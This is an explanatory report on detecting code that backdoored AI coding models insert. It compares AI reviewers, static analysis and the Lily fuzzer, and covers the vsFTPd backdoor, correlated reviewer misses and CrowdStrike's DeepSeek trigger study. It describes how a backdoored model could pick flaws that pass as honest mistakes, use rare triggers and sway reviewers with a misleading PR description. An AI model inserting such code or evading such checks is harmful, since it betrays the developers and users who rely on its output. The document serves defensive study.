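CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 changes (77%) but identified the real flaw in only 16 (52%). It did much worse when the flaw was a missing check, as human reviewers did in Braz and colleagues' experiment. It identified none of the seven flaws that required evidence from outside the changed files. CodeQL's standard security rules applied to 21 of the 31 cases and identified none of the flaws.

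PRGuard's apparent lead over CodeRabbit comes from cases biased in its favor. PRGuard had originally discovered 12 of the 31 flaws, using a different model. It named ten of these in the test, while CodeRabbit named four. The paper's counts imply that each tool named 12 of the other 19. The gap between how many flawed changes CodeRabbit blocked and how many of the flaws it named is also largest on the 12 that PRGuard had discovered. Those flaws had gone unnoticed in real projects and may be harder to find than most.

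With both models the researchers tried, PRGuard identified the flaw in all 37 cases where a change visibly removed a protection. It identified the flaw in only three of the seven cases where a change should have added a protection but didn't. A missing quantity check in new code is more like the second group.

The test provides less evidence about false alarms. CodeRabbit blocked none of the six harmless changes it received, but a tool that wrongly blocked a quarter of all harmless changes would block none of six about 18% of the time. PRGuard wrongly blocked four or five of 50, depending on the model. If it blocked 8% of all harmless changes, and one change in 10,000 contained a planted flaw, only about one block in 1,000 would be for a planted flaw. Ordinary changes would probably cause fewer false alarms, since the harmless changes in this test were repaired versions of vulnerable code.

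### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports much better precision. The company runs its reviewer on nearly all its own pull requests, and its engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The share of pull requests that get substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The tool comments on 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and on 31% of those shorter than 50 lines.

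These figures don't include a detection rate, because nobody planted flaws and counted how many the reviewer missed. An engineer who disagrees with a comment may ignore it without marking it as incorrect. The rise from 16% to 54% is more informative, because it suggests many changes had received only a quick look. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards they would not have noticed the problem.

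An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The team of 50 developers in the earlier calculation opens about 2,200 pull requests a month, so reviewing all of them would cost $33,000 to $55,000 a month. Cheaper AI reviewers exist, but Anthropic describes its own simpler tool as less thorough.

### AI models that sort alarms and repair code

A language model can also separate a scanner's real alarms from its false ones. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs (2026)*, the best method correctly classified 93% to 94% of alarms from an industrial code base. This would save reviewers a lot of reading. But the model checks only what the scanner has reported, so it can't catch a flaw for which the scanner has no rule.

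Some tools also repair the problems they find. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 tasks, asked a model to look for vulnerabilities, and sent its findings back to the model that had written the code. Scanners then found 42% fewer problems on average, or 57% fewer when the writing model also received the scanners' reports.

Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new type of problem, depending on the model and the method. Surikov's models had no backdoors, so these problems were accidental. A backdoored model could also insert malicious code while making a repair. A team should therefore review a repair as a new change, even if it responds to a security warning.

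### Why a second AI reviewer may miss the same flaw

Adding AI reviewers helps less when they miss the same flaws, as they may if they have learned from similar code. If three reviewers each miss one flaw in ten and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only one in a thousand. Yang, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *CyberDual* that three AI reviewers each caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 planted flaws in C and C++ libraries. All three missed 28 of the flaws, compared with about two expected if their misses were unrelated.

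Another check is more likely to catch what the reviewers missed if it works differently. Running the program is one option, because the result depends on what the code does rather than how it looks to a reader.

### How Lily detects a hidden function

An ordinary test catches an insertion only if someone thought of an input that exposes it. Fuzzing removes the need to choose each input by hand. A fuzzer starts with some sample inputs, alters them at random and runs the program on the results. When an altered input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer saves it and alters it further. A short program called a harness passes each input to the code under test.

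Fuzzing is good at finding accidental flaws. By August 2023, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects. But ordinary fuzzers mainly detect crashes and memory errors, and a hidden function that gives an attacker control of the machine can run without causing either.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) introduces Lily, a tool that looks for this kind of function. Lily monitors system calls, the requests a program must make to the operating system to do almost anything outside its own memory, such as open a file, start another program or use the network. For each input, Lily records which types of system call occurred, and this set is the input's profile.

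Lily examines a change in four steps:

1. It takes the inputs that the fuzzer saved while testing earlier versions and runs them on the new version. Their profiles define normal behaviour for the new version.
2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and compares the profile of each input the fuzzer saves with the normal ones. If there is an exact match, Lily treats the input as harmless.
3. If there is no match, it runs the same input on the old version. If the old version produces the same profile, the change didn't cause the behaviour, so Lily again treats the input as harmless.
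4. If the old version behaves differently, Lily raises an alarm. It then reports which of the changed lines the input ran and which lines led to the unusual system calls.

Lily therefore raises an alarm only if the behaviour is both unusual for the new version and absent from the old one. If a developer makes the program write every request to a log file, the new version makes a system call that the old one didn't, but the saved inputs trigger it too, so Lily classifies it as normal. A rare error message may look unusual, but Lily filters it out in the third step if the old version also produced it.

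On harmless changes, Lily raised false alarms in 14% of runs when it looked only for unusual behaviour, 10% when it looked only for new behaviour, and 0.2% when it required both.

### The vsFTPd backdoor

vsFTPd is a server program for transferring files. In 2011, attackers replaced its official release with a copy that contained a backdoor. Anyone who gave a username containing ":)" could open a remote command line with full control of the server.

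Kokkonis and colleagues ran Lily on the altered release and the official one before it. By changing its inputs, the fuzzer eventually produced a username containing ":)". This input reached code that no other input had, so the fuzzer saved it and Lily examined its profile.

The backdoor opened a network connection, waited for someone to connect and started a command line. None of the saved inputs produced that combination of system calls on the altered release, so the behaviour was unusual. Lily then gave the same username to the older release, which did not produce the combination either. This meant the behaviour was also new, so Lily raised an alarm.

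The two releases differed by 1,407 lines in five files. Lily narrowed these to seven lines in one file, including the ones that opened the connection and started the command line. It did this without a rule about smileys in usernames and without anyone having to notice the odd condition in the code. A reviewer could quickly see what those seven lines did.

### Detection and false alarms

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 programs, each with one backdoored change. Three of the backdoors came from real attacks, and the other ten were realistic examples made for research. The researchers also used 432 harmless changes and a set of complete releases, and repeated every test 20 times because fuzzing is partly random.

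| Alarms raised | Single changes | Complete releases |
|---|---|---|
| With a backdoor | 233 of 260 runs (90%) | 828 of 1,000 runs (83%) |
| Without a backdoor | 17 of 8,640 runs (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 runs (4.3%) |

If one change in 10,000 were harmful, about one in 23 of Lily's alarms would be real, compared with one in 626 for the scanner in the earlier example. The team of 50 developers would get four or five false alarms a month instead of about 110. Some of the harmless changes didn't affect the program's code, so the false alarm rate for code changes alone is probably closer to 0.25%. At that rate, about one alarm in 29 would be real.

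Most of the false alarms came from a few merges and releases. Twelve of the 17 on single changes came from four very large merges in the programming language PHP. On complete releases, 40 of the 43 came from two releases of one sound library, both of which caused an alarm in every run. Repeating the test wouldn't have removed those false alarms, but a maintainer would have had only two releases to investigate.

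The 90% detection rate applies only to code that the fuzzer can reach. On average, the fuzzer reached about 32% of the changed lines in the projects, mostly because the older harnesses covered only part of each program. It reached all 13 backdoors in at least one run, so the test didn't include any that were out of reach. If a backdoor were equally likely to be in any changed line, the detection rate could be closer to 30%. The researchers say that coverage is typically almost complete with modern harnesses.

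They also conclude that Lily could have prevented the real attacks on vsFTPd, PHP and ProFTPD, another file server. The conclusion is convincing for vsFTPd, where Lily detected the backdoor in every run. It is too strong for ProFTPD, because the real attack used a tampered release and Lily detected the backdoor in only 34 of 80 release runs. The researchers attribute the misses to early harnesses, but a single ten-minute run at the time of the attack might well have missed it.

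Lily is also less reliable if an attacker can tamper with the saved inputs that define normal behaviour. When the researchers simulated this, detection on single changes fell to 54%. A stricter mode restored detection to 90% but raised the false alarm rate to about 2.5%. At that rate, only about one alarm in 280 would be real. The researchers suggest using this mode periodically rather than on every change.

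They also recommend running Lily as an independent service, since maintainers of many projects can skip automatic checks. The XZ Utils attackers disabled fuzzing of the project. A team that uses a coding agent should protect the harness, saved inputs, test settings and list of permitted domains from the agent.

Lily can examine only the changes made after a team starts using it. If the program already contains a backdoor, both versions will behave the same way and Lily will not report it. The researchers suggest first auditing the program with a slower tool they developed earlier.

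### What these checks would catch in the shop

An AI reviewer has a good chance of catching the joined SQL query, because the dangerous line is in the diff and follows a well-known pattern. CodeRabbit named 13 of the 17 flaws that were present in the code. Lily would probably miss the query, because a harmful database query can produce the same types of system call as a harmless one, even if it returns every customer's record.

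For the order of −3 lamps, the closest evidence is that CodeRabbit found three of 14 missing checks. An AI reviewer might do better in the shop, because the price calculation could be in the same file as the form and most people know that a shop doesn't sell negative quantities. Lily would not raise an alarm, because the program makes the same types of system call for −3 lamps as for three. An ordinary test could catch the flaw every time if someone wrote one that ordered a negative quantity. A developer could also tell a fuzzer to report any order with a total below zero, so nobody would need to think of −3 in particular.

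A language model has probably seen the name `requests` often enough to recognize `requets` as a misspelling, but none of these tests measured this. The reviewer also has to read the file that names the package. CodeRabbit's documentation says it skips lockfiles by default, and Amro and Alalfi found that Copilot's early reviewer skipped `build.gradle`, where Android projects list their dependencies. The line `import requets` would still be visible in the shop's own code, but a malicious package that another package brings in might appear only in the lockfile.

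Lily could help detect a substituted package whose harmful code runs only on certain inputs. If the package stole passwords every time the program started, its system calls for doing so would appear for every input, and Lily would count them as normal. Package scanners and an isolated environment are better suited to that case. The researchers also tested Lily mainly on established programs and libraries that already had harnesses, but someone would have to write one for a new web shop.

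Catching the added script tag falls almost entirely to the AI reviewer. The shop's server handles the tag as ordinary page text, and the script runs in the customer's browser, which Lily doesn't monitor. An AI reviewer can see the tag and compare it with the request for a checkout page. But nobody in these studies tested whether it would flag the tag, and Amro and Alalfi list HTML, the language of web pages, among the file types that Copilot's early reviewer handled badly.

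## How the checks combine, and what one discovery reveals

No single check reliably catches all four of the shop's insertions, but a team can apply several checks to the same change. The combined protection depends on whether the checks miss the same insertions.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose the checks are independent, so that a miss by one says nothing about whether the next will also miss. The chance that an insertion passes all of them is then the product of the chances that it passes each:

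```
P(passes all) = (1 − d1) × (1 − d2) × ... × (1 − dn)
```

Here d1 is the first check's detection rate, d2 is the second's, and so on. At the 21% detection rate for the unchecked quantity, one reviewer misses the flaw 79% of the time, and two independent reviewers both miss it 0.79 × 0.79 = 62% of the time. At the 65% rate for SQL injection, two independent reviewers both miss the flaw 0.35 × 0.35 = 12% of the time.

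Harmless changes go through the same checks, so false alarms add up too. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of harmless changes, two reviewers will hold up nearly 10%. A check can also look valuable in the formula just because it flags almost everything. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), Meta's model Llama 4 flagged 91.3% of vulnerable C and C++ samples, but also 90.8% of safe ones. Adding it after one human reviewer would appear to cut the share of SQL injections that get through from 35% to 3%. But its alarms carry almost no information, and a team would soon ignore them.

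### Shared blind spots

Multiplying the checks' miss rates usually gives too optimistic an estimate, because some flaws are hard for every check to catch. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows that the value of combining techniques depends on how their misses are related as well as how good each technique is.

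If an attacker plants the SQL query half the time and omits the quantity check the other half, one reviewer misses 57% of the flaws on average. Two reviewers would both miss 12% of the SQL flaws and 62% of the missing quantity checks, which averages to 37%. Squaring 57% gives 32%, which is too low. An attacker who knows these rates would omit the quantity check every time and get 62% past both reviewers.

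Two checks can also catch more together than the formula predicts if they catch different kinds of insertion. Suppose half of all insertions are bad packages and half are unsafe queries, and one check catches every bad package while the other catches every unsafe query. Each check misses half of the insertions, so the formula predicts that 25% will pass both, but none will. A team therefore gains more from adding a check that catches a different kind of insertion than from adding one that catches the same kind.

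People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using programs that people had written separately to meet the same requirements. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, reports that 27 programmers each wrote a version and that many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent errors at the 99% confidence level.

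AI judges have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. They estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for equally correlated measurements gives the same result:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)
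                 = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)
                 = 3.5
```

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. These were general judges rather than code reviewers, but the three AI reviewers in Yang and colleagues' test also missed many of the same flaws.

Using a second AI reviewer from another company helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models shared a developer or a base architecture. Errors were also more correlated between more accurate models, so two excellent reviewers from different companies may still miss the same flaw. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

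A misleading description can also affect several reviewers at once. In one version of the test in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, favourable framing cut the share of vulnerable samples Llama 4 flagged from 91% to 54%. A backdoored agent that writes its own pull request description could influence both the AI and human reviewers with the same text.

For these reasons, a very small combined miss rate is hard to believe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the claimed failure rate is extremely low. A team that multiplies the miss rates of six checks and concludes that one insertion in a million gets through has the same problem, because it could never run enough trials to test that figure.

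### The four insertions against each check

In this table, "measured" means researchers tested a check on nearly the same flaw. "Inferred" means the conclusion follows from how the check works or from its results on similar flaws.

| Check | Joined SQL query | Order for −3 lamps | Substituted package | Added script source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Measured: 9 of 10 submitted it | Untested | Untested | Untested |
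| Human reviewer | Measured: 65% found it | Measured: 21% found it | Untested | Untested |
| Static analysis | Measured: 83% of files flagged, with a suitable rule | Inferred: missed, as no general rule applies | Inferred: missed, as the import is valid | Inferred: flagged only by a rule about scripts |
| Package and address checks | Not applicable | Not applicable | Inferred: an allowlist blocks it | Inferred: a strict content security policy blocks it |
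| AI reviewer | Inferred: probably found | Inferred: often missed | Untested | Untested |
| Running the code | Inferred: Lily misses it | Inferred: found if a test orders a negative quantity | Inferred: Lily may find it if only some inputs set it off | Inferred: Lily misses it, as it runs in the browser |

All seven untested cells involve a person or a model reading the code. For the package and the script, the case for protection therefore depends on the mechanical checks, whose effect follows from their design if the team sets them up properly.

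Only the SQL query has enough measured rates for a longer calculation. The developers in the first row used Oh and colleagues' backdoored generation tool, the reviewers took part in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, and the scanner result comes from Rubel and colleagues. If 90% of developers keep the query, an attentive reviewer misses 35% and a scanner misses 17%, about 5% of the planted queries get through:

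```
0.90 × 0.35 × 0.17 = 0.05
```

This is close to a best case, because the scanner had a rule suited to that query. Most developers in Bennett and colleagues' survey used no security scanner. Without one, if human review stopped 14% to 44% of such queries (the range estimated from He and colleagues' company), 50% to 77% would get through.

If the harm is to the developer's machine, a similar calculation for `requets` would have to leave out any check after installation.

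### Repeated insertions

A backdoored model that inserts code often gives the team more chances to notice. If each insertion has the same independent chance d of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of n insertions is:

```
P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − d)^n
```

At a detection rate of 21%, the chance of catching at least one of ten insertions is 1 − 0.79^10 = 91%. With three insertions, the chance is about even. But on average almost four insertions get through before someone catches one, so exposing the model may come too late to prevent harm.

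Independence is a strong assumption here, especially when the same reviewer sees every insertion. Suppose 21% of reviewers always notice a negative quantity and the rest never do. If one reviewer sees ten such insertions, the chance of discovering at least one is 21%, rather than the 91% that independence would give. If ten different reviewers each see one, the chance is 91% again.

The second look in Braz and colleagues' experiment suggests that the truth lies between these extremes. If each look had an independent 21% chance of finding the quantity flaw, two looks would find it 38% of the time, but only 32% of reviewers found it in at least one look. For SQL injection, the corresponding figures are 88% and 81%. Reviewers found both flaws less often than independence predicts, even though they were warned before the second look.

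A rare trigger leaves far fewer chances to catch the malicious code. Suppose the model inserts malicious code in one change in 10,000. The team of 50 developers that opens 2,200 pull requests a month would get one insertion about every four and a half months. At a 21% detection rate, the first catch would take almost two years on average.

A popular model has many more users who might notice a backdoor. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, although a download is not the same as a user. If the backdoor responded to a common request, a million changes would contain about 100 insertions at the same rate, and reviewers would catch about 21 of them. But those catches might be spread over 21 teams, each of which fixes what looks like an ordinary mistake. A large user base also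 doesn't help if the trigger is the name of one company, because nobody outside that company will see the insertion.

### From a flaw to a suspect model

Whether a team should suspect the model depends on how often honest models produce the same thing. Bayes' rule combines that rate with the team's earlier estimate of how common backdoored models are:

```
P(backdoored, given the flaw) = p × b / (p × b + (1 − p) × h)
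```

Here p is the share of models that are backdoored, b is how often a backdoored model produces the flaw, and h is how often an honest model does. Nobody knows the real values, so this example assumes that one model in 1,000 is backdoored and that a backdoored model always inserts its flaw.

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 models given one task each, 100 are backdoored, and all 100 produce the flaw. If the other 99,900 produce it in 44% of tasks, the overall failure rate in Veracode's tests, they contribute 43,956 flawed programs. Only 100 of the 44,056 flawed programs then come from backdoored models, so finding the flaw in a model's program raises the probability that the model is backdoored from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

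Now suppose the finding is a script from an unexplained outside domain, and that honest models add such a script in only one task in 100,000. The honest models together then produce about one of these scripts and the backdoored models produce 100, so the probability of a backdoor rises to about 99%.

| Finding | Assumed rate among honest models | Probability that the model is backdoored |
|---|---|---|
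| Common vulnerability | 44% | 0.2% |
| Wrong package name that installs | 0.05% | 67% |
| Unexplained outside domain | 0.001% | 99% |

The package rate is a rough estimate that multiplies two figures from *The Range Shrinks*: models invented 5% of package names, and someone had registered 1.1% of those invented names. The estimate leaves out accidental misspellings that match another real package, so 67% is probably too high.

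The result for the outside domain is also sensitive to the assumptions:

- If one model in a million is backdoored, the probability falls from 99% to 9%. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* says of the fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors that no solid evidence has ever established it. That doesn't show that backdoors are rare, but it leaves the starting estimate largely to guesswork.
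- If the backdoored model inserts the script in only 1% of its tasks, the probability is about 50%.
- If honest models include suspicious domains as often as *Scam2Prompt* found known malicious addresses (4.24%), the probability is about 2%, though the rate for a simple checkout page should be far lower than in that test.

For common flaws, changing the assumptions makes little difference. *CIPHER* (2026) tested seven models on cryptography tasks and found at least one vulnerability in 56% to 89% of their answers, depending on the model. If an honest model produces vulnerable code in 89% of such tasks, finding one more vulnerability leaves the probability of a backdoor at about 0.1%.

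A run of common flaws is weaker evidence of sabotage than it seems. If honest models produce flawed answers 44% of the time, ten flawed answers out of ten would raise the probability of sabotage to 79% if the answers were independent. But honest models tend to repeat the same mistake on similar tasks, so ten database queries with the same flaw may reflect only one habitual mistake.

The attacker therefore faces a trade-off. An unsafe query looks like a common honest mistake, so a team that finds it will probably fix it and keep using the model, but the attacker still has to reach the running program to exploit it. The added script gives the attacker direct control of the page, but once noticed, it is strong evidence of sabotage and contains a domain that investigators can trace. So a team should investigate an alarm about a new domain instead of just deleting the line.

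### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The security company CrowdStrike found that flaws in one model's code varied with a suspicious set of words, but the cause remained unclear. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers ran the full model themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

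The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added phrases to the system prompt that had nothing to do with how the code should work, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". They tested 121 configurations five times on each task, for 30,250 prompts per model. A language model then rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

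CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model's code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority there.

The mention of Tibet may not explain all of the rise from 19% to 27.2%. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which covers CrowdStrike's first results from September 2025, gives rates of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general and 42.1% for requests on behalf of the Islamic State. If the September and November figures come from the same tests, mentioning an industrial control system accounts for nearly half of the rise.

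CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine why DeepSeek's model wrote insecure code, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained it specifically to do so. It suggested that the cause might be emergent misalignment, in which training a model for one purpose makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks. Chinese rules require AI services to follow official values, and training to meet those rules may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups. The model may then have written worse code when a prompt mentioned those groups, without anyone intending it.

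A simpler explanation, mentioned in The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, is that the training data may contain fewer good programming examples connected with places like Tibet. Wording alone can also have large effects. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), ten models wrote less secure code as prompts became less well formed, and the rate of one class of flaw, poor handling of exceptional conditions, rose from 23% to 59%. CrowdStrike kept the task the same, so sloppy wording can't explain its result, but a change in flaw rates with the prompt doesn't prove intent.

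A user could learn almost nothing from a single flawed answer about whether the added phrase made the flaw more likely. Vulnerable code was only 1.4 times as likely with the Tibet prompt as without an added phrase. A tester would need about 400 answers under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, according to a standard calculation that treats the answers as independent.

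That is one reason not to make too much of a failed replication. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reported no effect and noted that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method. The closest attempt tested two of the trigger phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, for only 100 answers per condition. In one experiment, the AI judge rated 85% of the code as vulnerable without a trigger, which left little room for the rate to rise.

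A larger follow-up, Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the effect varied between them. Telling the model that the code was for a US government agency raised Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score by 130% and those of two other Chinese models by 20% and 5%. The score of the fourth, Kimi K2.5, did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen, a US government contractor, recommends banning Chinese models from government work and promotes its own ability to test them, so it has an interest in alarming results. Yet it too reports no backdoors and no proof that the flaws were intentional.

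### Records that connect separate findings

Finding the cause requires comparing many outputs, which an organisation can do only if it kept them. A diff shows the final code, but usually not which model wrote it or what the developer asked for. For each change that a model helped to write, an investigator would need:

- the model's name, version and source, with a hash of the weights file if the company runs the model itself, because a tampered copy can carry the same name as the original
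- the complete prompt, including the system prompt, where BadSeek's trigger was
- the model's original output, before anyone edited it, and any commands that an agent ran
- the settings and the date, since a provider may update a hosted model
- a link to the resulting change, and a note of any flaw that someone later found in it.

The last item matters because developers may correct a suspicious line without reporting it. If one developer at the shop deletes a script that uses a strange domain, and another deletes a script with the same domain a month later, neither has much reason to suspect the model. A search of the saved outputs would show that the same copy of the model wrote both scripts, and whether it had added the domain anywhere else.

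Investigators can then run the saved prompt repeatedly, in isolation, on the suspect model and on a trusted copy of the original. If only the suspect model adds the domain, they can remove parts of the prompt until the script disappears, which may reveal the trigger. A few runs may be enough to detect a backdoor that nearly always activates, but an effect as small as the one CrowdStrike reported would take hundreds. Booz Allen similarly points out that buyers who run each prompt once before approving a model see only one of the many answers it could give.

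Some models also write a reasoning trace before the answer, which is worth saving. In one of Booz Allen's tests, the trace from MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against helping with military systems, but the model still wrote the code, which had more problems than usual. Such a trace can suggest why an answer was worse, but it can't show whether the model's maker wanted that result.

Prompts may contain passwords, customer data or unpublished code, so the organisation has to restrict access to these records and decide how long to keep them. It could still share the model's hash and the suspicious domain with other companies without revealing the prompts. If each company sees a backdoor only once or twice, a match between companies may be the first sign that the insertions have a common source.
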